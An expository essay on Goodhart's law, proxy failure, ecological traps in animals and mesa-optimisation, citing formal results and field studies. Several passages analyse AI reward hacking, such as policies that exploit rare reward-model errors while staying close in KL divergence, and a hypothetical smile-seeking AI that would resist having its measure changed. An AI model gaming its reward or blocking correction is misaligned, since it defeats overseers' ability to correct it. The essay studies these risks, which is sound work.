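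Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for cases where the value and the error have different variances or depend on each other. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, the share of a very high score that is true value is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives a share of one half, as in the table. If the error is independent of the true value and has three times its variance, the share falls to a quarter. Their result assumes that a is larger than b, which keeps the share positive.

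When V and X are jointly normal, the average true value rises in a straight line with the score, so a measure that is useful for choosing among ten options stays useful for choosing among a million. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Among only the highest scorers, the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero as the cutoff rises, but their average true value still rises without limit. A measure can work at first and do damage later only if some part of this model changes.

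### What large errors can do

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, which makes extreme values far more common than in a bell curve. Suppose true values are still standard normal, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. An error above 20 then occurs in about one in 8,000 options, while a true value above 20 practically never occurs. Almost every option with a score above 20 will therefore have an ordinary true value and a huge error.

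*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. As the system demands higher and higher scores, the average true value of the options that qualify returns to the average of all options, so the benefit of choosing disappears. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail of the kind where a large sum of two errors is almost always due to just one of them. It also assumes that the true value has a finite average and a sufficiently thinner tail than the error.

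They also prove that the average true value rises without limit if the true value has no upper bound, the error is independent of it, and the error's tail thins out quickly enough, as a normal distribution's does.

With independent errors, picking the top scorers can't be worse on average than picking at random, because a higher true value always makes it easier for an option to reach a given score. The word "catastrophic" in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's title is misleading if it suggests otherwise. Stricter selection can still undo earlier gains, however. They show that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so it would be better to stop selecting earlier. By their rough estimate, with such errors, even a measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may become counterproductive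 once it is used to pick fewer than about the top half of the options. Safely picking the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995.

A common safeguard in AI training does not solve the problem of heavy tails. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of its outputs before and after this training. They hope that if the language model's answers stay close to familiar ones, the reward model will score them accurately.

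Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, some policy can gain as high an average reward as you like with as little drift as you like. Suppose the reward model mistakenly awards a million points to an answer that the original model gives once in ten million attempts. If the trained model gives it once in 100,000 attempts instead, this answer's contribution to the average reward rises from 0.1 to 10. The other 99,999 answers can stay the same, so the KL penalty is tiny and the model is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, and they note that training may well produce a different one.

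They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The rewards were mostly close to normally distributed, although one set of random inputs gave an ambiguous result. They then searched for text with extreme rewards and found none that a language model could have exploited at low KL divergence. This is encouraging, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

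Even thin-tailed errors can make a goal fail if they depend on the true value. Suppose a measure is exact for very good and very bad options but erratic for mediocre ones. If the errors for mediocre options vary more than true values do, nearly all of the very highest scores will belong to mediocre options, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) saw true performance decline when they optimised hard against a reward model.

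When the error depends on the true value, picking the highest score can also be worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. The highest scores then come from very bad options that the measure greatly overrates, and the average true value of the top scorers falls without limit. The molecular smiley faces would fit this pattern if counting smiles worked well for ordinary activities and failed most badly for the most harmful ones.

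In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true value is never below 0 and averages 1, and large errors are more common when the true value is low. As the score threshold for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options falls toward 0, the worst possible. The error in this example has a heavy tail, but a somewhat thinner tail makes the decline faster. With one such thinner tail, raising an already high threshold tenfold cuts the average true value by a factor of 100. The thickness of the tail therefore matters less in this example than which options have large errors.

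### When the measure leaves something out

A measure can be accurate about everything it covers and still do harm by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose measure includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. The person wants more of every attribute, but all of them draw on limited resources.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality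 in the measure. The amounts below are invented to fit this set-up, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

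A system that could only raise the score to 10 would do as much good as possible. A stronger one undoes that good by the time the score reaches 14, then destroys almost 2 more points of true value in gaining the last 0.14. The harm comes from continuing to take attention away from diversity and well-being after the trade stops being worthwhile, not from measurement errors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its measure will be at its minimum. That minimum may be tolerable, but under two stronger conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete measure eventually pushes the true value below any given level. First, every large enough change to the world must be impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the attributes contribute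 separately to both value and resource use, increasing any attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

The result depends on demanding conditions. In the model every attribute competes with the others, but in practice some valued things support each other. If an unhappy community drives advertisers away, a system that maximises revenue has an incentive to protect well-being even though the measure leaves it out. The result applies most clearly to things people value that add nothing to the score and use resources that could raise it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that this and other formal work on Goodhart's law does not directly address which models would be informative about human extinction, so a result about four attributes can't establish how bad a real outcome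 would be.

Leaving things out is nevertheless normal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to a contract, which can't cover every circumstance because that would be impossible or too costly. People cope by planning to renegotiate or by letting a court fill the gaps. The paper suggests that AI researchers should likewise assume they usually can't write a perfect reward function, and design systems with that in mind.

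Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to do this. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so any gain in a suitably chosen score is also a gain in true value. This is difficult because the robot must protect things that nobody has listed. In the second, the person watches what happens and regularly gives the robot a new score, made up of the attributes that matter most at the time. In the recommender example, the designers would switch to diversity and well-being once these had become scarce.

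Regular updates to the robot's measure guarantee an improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. This is close to the condition Wiener attached to his warning. The robot must also let the person change its measure. The smile-seeking AI would have a reason to prevent that, because its current measure counts smiles and a new one would lead to fewer of them.

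## Animals and people in environments that selection did not prepare them for

In the fable of the smile-seeking AI, a measure that once tracked human happiness stops tracking it. A cue that insects use to find water has failed in a similar way. Many species that breed in water find it by the polarised light its surface reflects, which is light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Roads and glass buildings also polarise light, and can do so more strongly than a stream. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes aquatic insects laying their eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, mention caddis flies that mate and lay their eggs on panes of glass.

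These insects still have all their abilities, including flying, mating and picking out strongly polarising surfaces. Picking out such surfaces used to lead them to water, but now it leads some of them to a road.

### Why the response outlasts its usefulness

An insect has to choose where to lay its eggs by something it can detect now, because it can't know how many of its young will survive there. Birds have the same problem when they choose a breeding site. Migratory birds often have little time to choose, so according to *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*, they may go by signs such as the vegetation, the food supply or the presence of other birds. These signs have to indicate what the site will be like later, when there are chicks to feed.

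Selection spreads the tendency to lay eggs on polarising surfaces if females that have it leave more surviving young than other females and their daughters inherit it. The insect doesn't need to know why the response works. It responds to asphalt in the same way, and nothing inside it detects the mistake. Laying on polarising surfaces is a proxy goal, and a road beside a stream is a distinguishing situation.

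Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that present conditions explain nothing about how an organism is built, because selection built it earlier and without foresight. In their view, if an animal's behaviour helps it reproduce today, this is either chance or a sign that today's conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to its adaptations. They later described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Read the Sequences) takes its title from this phrase and compares an adaptation to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, whatever its designer intended.

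*Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) separates two claims that are easy to confuse. A trait is an adaptation if past selection produced it because of what it did, whereas a behaviour is adaptive if it promotes reproduction now. Either claim can be true without the other. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone reproduce today. Stepping out of the way of a lorry is adaptive, although humans have not evolved a specific mechanism for detecting lorries.

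Symons quotes the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested that a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", lies behind the variety of human social systems. Symons replied that such a rule can't exist on its own, just as a chess program can't consist only of the instruction to win. The program also needs ways to judge positions and find moves, and an animal needs ways to recognise food, mates and danger. If people followed Dunbar's rule, they would adjust their behaviour in a new environment to keep raising as many children as conditions allowed. If they have only a collection of separate responses, some of these will keep working there and others will not.

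Symons also objected to calling maladaptive behaviour "off track". He argued that no such track exists, because the organism has no goal of maximising its fitness and no designer wanted it to reproduce. An insect that lays its eggs on a road has therefore not abandoned a goal it once had. Biologists judge the behaviour by its effect on fitness, and whether selection optimises anything is a separate question.

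Even a good record of how animals behaved before a change may not show how they will behave afterwards. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, illustrate this with a standard model of competition for food. An animal can act as a hawk, which fights for the food, or as a dove, which gives way to hawks and shares with other doves. If the food is worth 1 unit and a fight does 2 units of harm, the population settles where animals act as hawks half the time and gain an average of 0.25 units per encounter.

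This could happen because half the animals are always hawks, because every animal chooses at random, or because each one adjusts its aggression to the value of the food. If the value of the food then falls to 0.5, hawks in the first population lose an average of 0.125 per encounter and doves gain 0.125. In the second population, every animal averages zero. In the third, the animals fight less and gain an average of 0.1875. As with the corner mouse, different rules produced the same average behaviour until conditions changed.

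### What it takes to show that animals are in a trap

An evolutionary trap occurs when a cue that once led organisms to good outcomes now leads them to choose worse ones. Biologists usually call it an ecological trap when the choice is where to live or breed. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, distinguish severe traps, which animals prefer over better habitat, from equal-preference traps, which they choose about as readily as better habitat. Red-backed shrikes in north-west Europe are in a severe trap because they prefer open land created by farming, although they breed less successfully there than in nearby forests.

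Animals that do badly in a poor place may not prefer it. Stronger rivals may have pushed them there, or they may not know of anywhere better or be able to reach it. Biologists therefore have to measure both preference, meaning what the animals choose when free to choose, and fitness, meaning how well they survive and reproduce with each option. Ideally they measure both before and after the environment changes, since a preference that was always harmful would need some other explanation.

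Studying both preference and breeding success can take years. *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* (Courtois, Garant and colleagues, 2021) used ten years of records from a network of 400 nest boxes in southern Quebec.

Insects that feed on plants are easier to test, because researchers can offer them a choice of leaves and then see how their young grow. Garlic mustard is an invasive plant in North America. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* reports that a native butterfly, *Anthocharis midea*, lays eggs on it, sometimes in preference to other plants, although the caterpillars can't survive there. The caterpillars avoid eating it if they have a choice, so only the mother's response goes wrong, but she decides where they hatch.

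### A butterfly that came to depend on cattle

A population can also evolve its way into a trap. At Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, Nevada, *Euphydryas editha* checkerspot butterflies originally laid their eggs on a small native annual, *Collinsia parviflora*. Cattle ranchers had introduced ribwort plantain, which lives longer. At first no females preferred plantain, but a few readily accepted it. According to *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, caterpillars survived better on plantain from the first time the butterflies used it, before the population had adapted to it.

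*Plantago species are emerging model organisms for functional genomics and stress biology* summarises a 2018 study by Singer and Parmesan of butterflies that evolved a preference for plantain on ranched land. Years later the ranching stopped and other plants took over the land. The butterflies died out, although their original host plant was still abundant.

At each stage selection favoured the butterflies that did best under the conditions at the time, regardless of the plantain's dependence on cattle. A population with mixed preferences would have done slightly worse while the ranch was running, but some of its members would probably have been on *Collinsia* when the plantain disappeared.

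This is one of the better documented traps, because researchers were already watching early in the shift to plantain. Mortier and Bonte criticize biologists for often claiming traps without evidence about earlier preferences, but they cite Singer and Parmesan's work as an exception. The evidence still comes from a single meadow, where nobody could rerun events with the cattle left in place.

### Spider mites that kept choosing cucumber

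Mortier and Bonte unintentionally produced a trap in the laboratory while testing whether an animal's choice of habitat would evolve if they selected for it. They used the two-spotted spider mite, a greenhouse pest that feeds on many plants and has a new generation every week or two. Their mites came from a stock that had been living on tomato.

The experiment had three selection treatments, each with four separate populations. In each of ten generations, the researchers put 100 females from each population on a small strip of film across a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf. The mites couldn't eat the film, so they had to leave it, and for 24 hours they could walk freely between the leaves. In the first treatment, only the females found on tomato at the end became parents of the next generation. In the second, only those found on cucumber did. In the third, the researchers took females from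 tomato in odd generations and from cucumber in even ones, so that selection didn't consistently favor either choice. All the selected mites then bred on tomato for 13 days before the next round of selection.

They also tested how well the mites reproduced on each plant at the beginning and end. To remove the effects of upbringing, they first raised a generation on bean, the best host for these mites. They then put single young females on tomato, cucumber or bean. They counted the eggs each female laid in six days and the daughters that had almost reached adulthood after 12 days.

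The mites' choice did not evolve in any of the treatments, and they chose cucumber more often than tomato throughout. At the start they reproduced about equally well on the two plants, but by the end they did better on tomato, so they were choosing the worse host more often.

This surprised the researchers because they had made selection as strong as they could. In the tomato treatment, a female that chose cucumber left no descendants. The species can adapt to a new host plant in about 15 generations, and the steady preference for cucumber suggested that mites inherit it at least partly. Mortier and Bonte think the population probably lacked variation in preference. If nearly all the mites had the same inherited tendency, the ones on tomato after 24 hours had mostly got there by chance, and their daughters would be no more likely than other mites to prefer tomato.

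The trap also arose in an unusual way, because neither plant changed. The mites' performance on cucumber fell relative to tomato, while their preference stayed the same. This happened in the selected populations and also in the original stock, which the researchers had left on tomato. Mortier and Bonte suggest that chance genetic changes made the mites worse at living on cucumber, while selection maintained their ability to live on tomato.

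Mites raised on cucumber chose it more often than mites raised on tomato did, so experience plays some part in the preference. The tomato-raised mites also leaned towards cucumber, which suggests an inborn preference as well, but only a test with mites raised on a third plant could have confirmed this. Mortier and Bonte presume that the preference evolved when cucumber offered better food or more protection from predators, but no one observed such a time. The two plants appeared equally good at the start, but that test used the daughters of only eight females and could have missed a real difference. And because all the mites bred on tomato, those that chose cucumber never experienced the disadvantage they would have had if they had stayed there.

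### Sturgeon that spawn by the moon

Climate change may be making the new moon a less reliable spawning cue for lake sturgeon, a long-lived North American fish. Lake sturgeon swim up rivers to spawn in spring, and the early spawners start around the new moon. In cold water, their young begin drifting downstream about 30 days later, roughly one lunar month, so they drift in the darkness of the next new moon, when predators that hunt by sight have trouble finding them. Warmer water speeds up their development. In earlier research, young sturgeon were ready to drift 13.5 days sooner at an average of 18.3°C than at 15.4°C. That is almost half a lunar month, enough to move the drift from a new moon to a nearly full one.

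Riedy, Wassink and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, measured how dangerous such conditions are. They raised sturgeon eggs from eight families at either 10°C or 18°C. The larvae from the warmer water were smaller, averaging 19.1 mm long instead of 21.9 mm. The researchers released larvae into an artificial stream with two rock bass, either in darkness or in light as bright as a moonlit night. Young fish of another species and mayfly larvae drifted alongside the sturgeon, and each trial used either 32 or 8 of each kind of prey. After an hour, the researchers counted the surviving sturgeon. They tested each family in all eight combinations of temperature, light and prey number, making 64 trials.

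The survival rates below are calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model.

| Drifting prey | Light | Raised at 10°C | Raised at 18°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Dark | 69% | 58% |
| Many | Moonlit | 43% | 19% |
| Few | Dark | 17% | 19% |
| Few | Moonlit | 10% | 6% |

The larvae of early spawners have traditionally been large and drifted in the dark among many other prey, conditions in which 69% survive. If a warm spring makes them smaller and brings them out under a bright moon, the survival rate falls to 19%. Drifting without other prey around them reduces survival even more, probably because a predator can eat only so much in an hour.

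Riedy and colleagues conclude that lake sturgeon are vulnerable to an evolutionary trap. Records from one river show that spawning now starts earlier, and at less regular dates, than it did two decades ago. But the experiment measured the survival of larvae, not the adults' choice of when to spawn. Early spawning would be a trap only if the fish could do better by spawning at another time. Late spawners' young usually drift as small larvae, when there is more moonlight and predators have few other prey, and only 6% survived in those conditions. By these figures, early spawners in a warm, moonlit spring would be worse off than their ancestors, but they would still do better than late spawners as long as other prey stayed plentiful.

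### A taste for sugar

*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers who study people usually speak of evolutionary mismatch instead of traps. The standard example is the taste for sugar. In the popular version, from Yudkowsky's essay, taste buds once led people to scarce and valuable calories and now lead them to ice cream. He traces a path from eating chocolate to getting fat, going on fewer dates and having fewer children, but gives no figures for any step.

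The taste for sugar has clearly persisted in places where sugar is cheap, and eating too much of it damages people's health. It is less clear that eating too much sugar leaves them with fewer descendants, because many of the diseases that come from overeating develop in middle age or later, when most people have already had their children. The taste is therefore a good example of a response that has outlasted its original circumstances, but a weaker example of one that now lowers fitness.

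Symons describes a case with better evidence of harm. About half the men and a third of the women among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, smoked tobacco and cannabis, which had only recently reached them. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work two hours for a 12-hour supply, and walk back the same day. Smoking badly harmed their health. Men who smoked tended to own less, and men who owned less were less likely to obtain wives. These correlations don't prove that smoking kept any man from marrying, but they link a new substance to reproduction, which the chocolate story does not.

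Unlike the insects on the road, people made much of their new environment themselves. Nobody in the distant past could eat ice cream, however much they would have liked it. As people became better at producing what they enjoy, they gave themselves more options, and some of these satisfied an old taste without the benefit that used to come with it.

### Do small families pay off later?

Selection favoured sexual desire and attachment to infants, and for most of human history these were enough to produce descendants. With contraception, couples can now have sex for decades and raise one child or none. People who aimed to maximise their fitness would hardly use contraception this way in a rich and safe country, where they could bring up far more children than most people do.

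Contraception looks like a trap only if biological fitness is the sole measure. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues propose judging human traps by their effect on well-being too. By that standard, contraception is mostly a benefit, because it lets people decide when to have children and how many.

Even then, having fewer children might lead to more descendants in the long run. Parents with two children can give each of them more money, attention and schooling, and those children might go on to have large families of their own. But a couple with two children must average twice as many grandchildren per child to have as many grandchildren as a couple with four.

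Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They followed about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. People who had fewer children had descendants who did better socially and economically, and the advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. But those descendants did not have more children of their own, so the people with larger families still had more descendants in the long run.

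This is strong evidence that Swedish parents were not limiting their families in the way that would maximise their descendants. It fits better with the view that parents respond to how much it takes to give children a good start in life. In the past, a good start may well have also led to more grandchildren. A rule like Dunbar's would have produced larger families in these circumstances.

The study covers only one country in a period of growing wealth, and a few generations can't show whether rich families would survive a rare disaster better than poor ones. Most of the people studied had also finished having children before the contraceptive pill arrived in the 1960s, so their records are evidence about choosing a small family by any means, not about the pill. Many people want children very much but want only two, and the records don't support the simpler account that people want sex and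 have no interest in children.

### How organisms get out of traps

An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives its mistake and faces the same choice again, so an insect that dies after landing on a road cannot learn from it. Long-lived birds have a better chance of learning. In *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, Kloskowski (2021) studied how they use that chance.

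Red-necked grebes in eastern Poland nest on carp farm ponds. Farmers stock some ponds with newly hatched fish, which are too small to be worth eating in spring but become good food for chicks by early summer. They stock other ponds with year-old fish. A few of these are small enough for adult grebes to eat in spring, so the ponds seem promising, but later the fish are too big for chicks to swallow, and they reduce the supply of insects and amphibians. Many broods on these ponds fail, yet the grebes choose the two kinds of pond about equally often.

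Kloskowski followed marked birds from one year to the next. Birds that had bred on a bad pond moved in 33 of 40 cases, while birds from good ponds moved in only 12 of 53. Rivals probably didn't drive the birds off the bad ponds, because 27 of the 33 abandoned ponds stayed empty the next year. The birds also seemed to know where they were going, since 25 of the 33 moves were to a pond that had been good the year before, and many birds had visited their new pond in advance.

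Many of the grebes were trapped again, because the farmers kept changing the fish. Depending on the place and the year, between a fifth and all of the ponds switched from good to bad or from bad to good. Where all of them switched, a grebe that left a bad pond for one that had been good the year before always ended up on another bad pond, and would have done well by staying. Learning got the grebes away from a bad pond, but their rule of staying after a success and moving after a failure works only if good ponds tend to remain good, as they do in nature. Tooby and Cosmides make a similar point about human planning, which they think still sorts new situations into categories that evolved to fit old ones.

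Selection in the new environment can also rid a population of a harmful preference, provided that its members differ in the preference and pass the difference on. Without such inherited differences the preference persists, as it did in the spider mites. Slow-breeding animals face a further difficulty, because their surroundings may change again before a better response has spread.

Mortier and Bonte argue that a trap should last longest if the preference for a habitat is inborn. If animals instead prefer whatever habitat they grew up in, a trap should gradually fade, provided the population survives long enough. A few animals will end up in the better habitat by accident, and their young will grow up preferring it. Because these young are more numerous, the preference will spread without any genetic change.

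### How common traps are

The number of reported traps is weak evidence of how often new environments mislead animals. Biologists have much more reason to study and publish a case in which animals choose something that kills their young than one in which a species met something new and carried on as before. Some of the reports may also be mistaken. Mortier and Bonte note that researchers have often inferred a trap from poor performance without testing what the animals prefer.

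The evidence on introduced plants is more balanced, because researchers have followed insects that did well on them as well as insects that did badly. *Preference, performance, and chemical defense in an endangered butterfly* notes that some butterflies lay on introduced plants where few of their young survive, while others adopt the new plant successfully, either because they adapt to it or because it already suits them. Even the checkerspots of Schneider's Meadow did well on plantain until the ranching stopped. Butterflies of the same species at Rabbit Meadow also benefited as soon as they moved to a new host.

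People's responses often carry over to new things too. Human eyes and reflexes evolved without traffic, but they help people avoid lorries because a lorry, like a charging animal, looks larger as it approaches. Symons points out that much of the environment people develop in, such as gravity and temperature, is probably still within its historical range. A new environment causes trouble only when it breaks the particular connection a response depends on.

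Traps can do great damage even if they are rare. Hale and colleagues simulated 2,688 landscapes with and without traps, and the traps reduced population growth or survival in almost all of them. The harm was greatest when traps made up a large share of the habitat, attracted animals strongly and greatly reduced their survival or breeding. The share of habitat and the size of the loss in survival or breeding correspond to β and C in the corner mouse model. But Hale and colleagues put the traps into their landscapes themselves, so the simulations can't show how many real landscapes contain them. To find out, biologists would have to start from a list of environmental changes instead of a list of failures, and record how every affected species responded.

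## How one optimising process produces another

Over many generations, selection gave the grebes on the carp ponds a rule for learning, which each bird then used to choose its own nesting sites. Selection is the outer optimising process, which shapes the animal, and learning is an inner one, which the animal carries out. For an AI system, training can be the outer process. The inner process may pursue something different from what the outer one favoured.

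### From selection and design to behaviour

Selection affects a learning animal's behaviour through several steps. It makes some genes more common than others, and the genome guides the growth of a brain with reward circuits. These circuits respond to things like warmth or sweetness and make the animal more likely to repeat what it just did. What the animal learns in this way guides its behaviour. With a trained AI system, a designer chooses a reward function, training uses it to adjust a network, and the network produces the behaviour. In both cases, a proxy can enter at any step.

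| Step | Learning animal | Trained AI system | How a proxy can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to reward | Selection favours genes that lead to more descendants, and the genome stores them | A designer picks a reward function and stores it as a program | The reward may be for something that only usually goes with the intended result |
| Giving feedback | Reward circuits respond to what the senses detect | The reward function scores each step | An imitation may set off the same response as the real thing |
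| Learning | Experience changes connections in the brain, which are lost at death | Training changes the network's weights, which developers can copy | The learner may come to rely on a cue that always came before the reward |
| Acting | The brain chooses an action | The network chooses an action | New circumstances may separate the cue from the reward, or the reward from the intended result |

This is only one way to match the two chains. Some writers compare selection with training itself, and the dispute over human evolution is partly about which comparison is fairer.

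### In what sense selection optimises

Over many generations, selection can produce an organ as effective as the eye. But selection has no aim, and nothing in nature calculates fitness. Unlike a reward function, which is a fixed program, fitness depends on the environment, so a thick coat may raise an animal's fitness in a cold century and lower it in a warm one.

Fitness also depends on what other animals do, so selection can leave a whole population worse off. In the game of hawks and doves described earlier, a population of doves would share the food and gain 0.5 each per encounter. A single hawk among them would take all the food and gain 1, so hawks would spread until the average gain had halved to 0.25, even though selection favoured the more successful strategy at every step.

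It is therefore misleading to say that evolution wanted descendants, or that it maximises one fixed quantity. The objection does not apply to the narrower claim that, in a given population and environment, some inherited variants do better than others, and that what made them do better may stop working elsewhere. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use evolution to illustrate how training might work, but they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

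### Why it can pay to reward a proxy

In a simulation, researchers can fix the measure that the outer process optimises and see which rewards it selects. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, did this with an agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. These locations stayed the same throughout an agent's life but varied from one life to the next.

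Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent started with no information about the grid and learned by trial and error, over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, which actions brought the most reward in the long run.

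The outer search tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. It judged them by the average fitness of the agents that learned from them. This was the best one:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
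| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

This reward function penalises thirst in a hungry agent, although thirst has no effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one did the same. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. A reward difference of 0.04 between the two hungry states (thirsty and not thirsty) worked best. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

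The thirst penalty helps because the agent's life is short. An agent rewarded only for eating gets no immediate sign that drinking was useful. It has to drink, reach the food before it gets thirsty again, and eat, often enough to connect the drink with the meal. With the penalty, it learns straight away that drinking is good. The outer search can supply this information because drinking helps in every world it tests. The location of the water changes from life to life, so each agent has to learn that for itself.

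With unlimited time in an unchanging world, this kind of agent could learn the best behaviour from a reward for fitness alone. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 follow-up paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, quotes a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human preferences. A person who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by aiming to do just that, but someone without this understanding does better by also valuing intermediate things, such as food and sex.

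The follow-up paper includes a case where even a longer life wouldn't help. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and can see a worm only when it reaches that end. Whenever it eats one, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its moves, but its model of the world doesn't include where it has already looked, so it keeps expecting food where it last found some. When rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck and averaged about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random averaged 61. The best reward function gave a small reward for eating and a much larger one for doing things the bird hadn't done recently, and birds with this reward averaged 409.

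In these experiments a central search ranked the reward functions. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection. Its agents inherit slightly altered reward functions from their parents and die of hunger or old age, so the reward functions that spread are those of agents that survive and reproduce.

### What happens when the world changes

Singh and colleagues tested rewards only in the kinds of world they had been selected in, but the published values allow some predictions about other worlds. If the worm always reappeared in the same place, the bird could stay there and eat at every step. But by the bird's own reward, eating again immediately would be worth about 0.15, while an action it hadn't taken for ten steps would be worth about 0.89, so it would keep leaving the food to visit the empty corridors. The bird rewarded only for eating, which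 did badly before, would probably stay and eat.

In the world with food and water, the effect depends on what changes. If agents could eat while thirsty, the thirst penalty would do no harm, because a thirsty agent that eats gets a reward of 1.0 and has no reason to leave the food. But suppose the food moved much farther from the water. A meal gives 0.51 more reward than a step spent hungry but not thirsty, and each thirsty step takes away an extra 0.04, so a meal makes up for roughly 13 thirsty steps. If each meal required 30 thirsty steps, the agent would get more reward by staying beside the water and never eating, which would reduce its fitness to zero.

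More learning wouldn't correct this, because the agent learns to get more reward, and the reward itself no longer fits the world. The outer search could correct it by testing reward functions in the new world, but that would take many more lifetimes.

A proxy reward can also fail when the learner improves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an agent that can reach a valuable goal only rarely, and only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state. Suppose the goal has a value of 100, the intermediate state has a value of −1, and the agent must wait about 1,000 steps between attempts. Repeatedly pursuing the goal is then worth about 0.1 per step. If a designer who wants to encourage progress gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead, an agent that optimises fully will stay there for ever, earning 1 per step by the designer's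 measure when the true value is −1. A weaker learner might never discover that it can earn more by staying, and the extra reward might even help it find the goal.

### When a network does its own searching

Singh and colleagues built learning or planning into their agents, whereas Hubinger and colleagues ask whether training could produce an inner optimiser that nobody had built. Their definition of "optimiser" is narrow: a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, and neither is a simple thermostat.

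"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimiser, and a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser. The inner alignment problem is how to make such a network's own objective match the one used in training. The outer alignment problem is how to make the training objective match what the designers want.

Their main reason to expect inner search is that it copes well with variety. They measure optimisation by how many times a process halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can do P units of this work, and the network will meet N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. If building a search procedure that does x units of work costs f(x), the total for each situation is

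(P − f(x)) / N + x

The effort of preparing ready-made responses is divided among all situations, whereas the search can work entirely on the current one. For example, let P be 1,000 and suppose that a search procedure worth 10 units takes 500 to build.

| Kinds of situation | Ready-made responses only | With a search procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

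Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this model rests on questionable assumptions. Real situations usually have something in common, so one response can often work in many of them.

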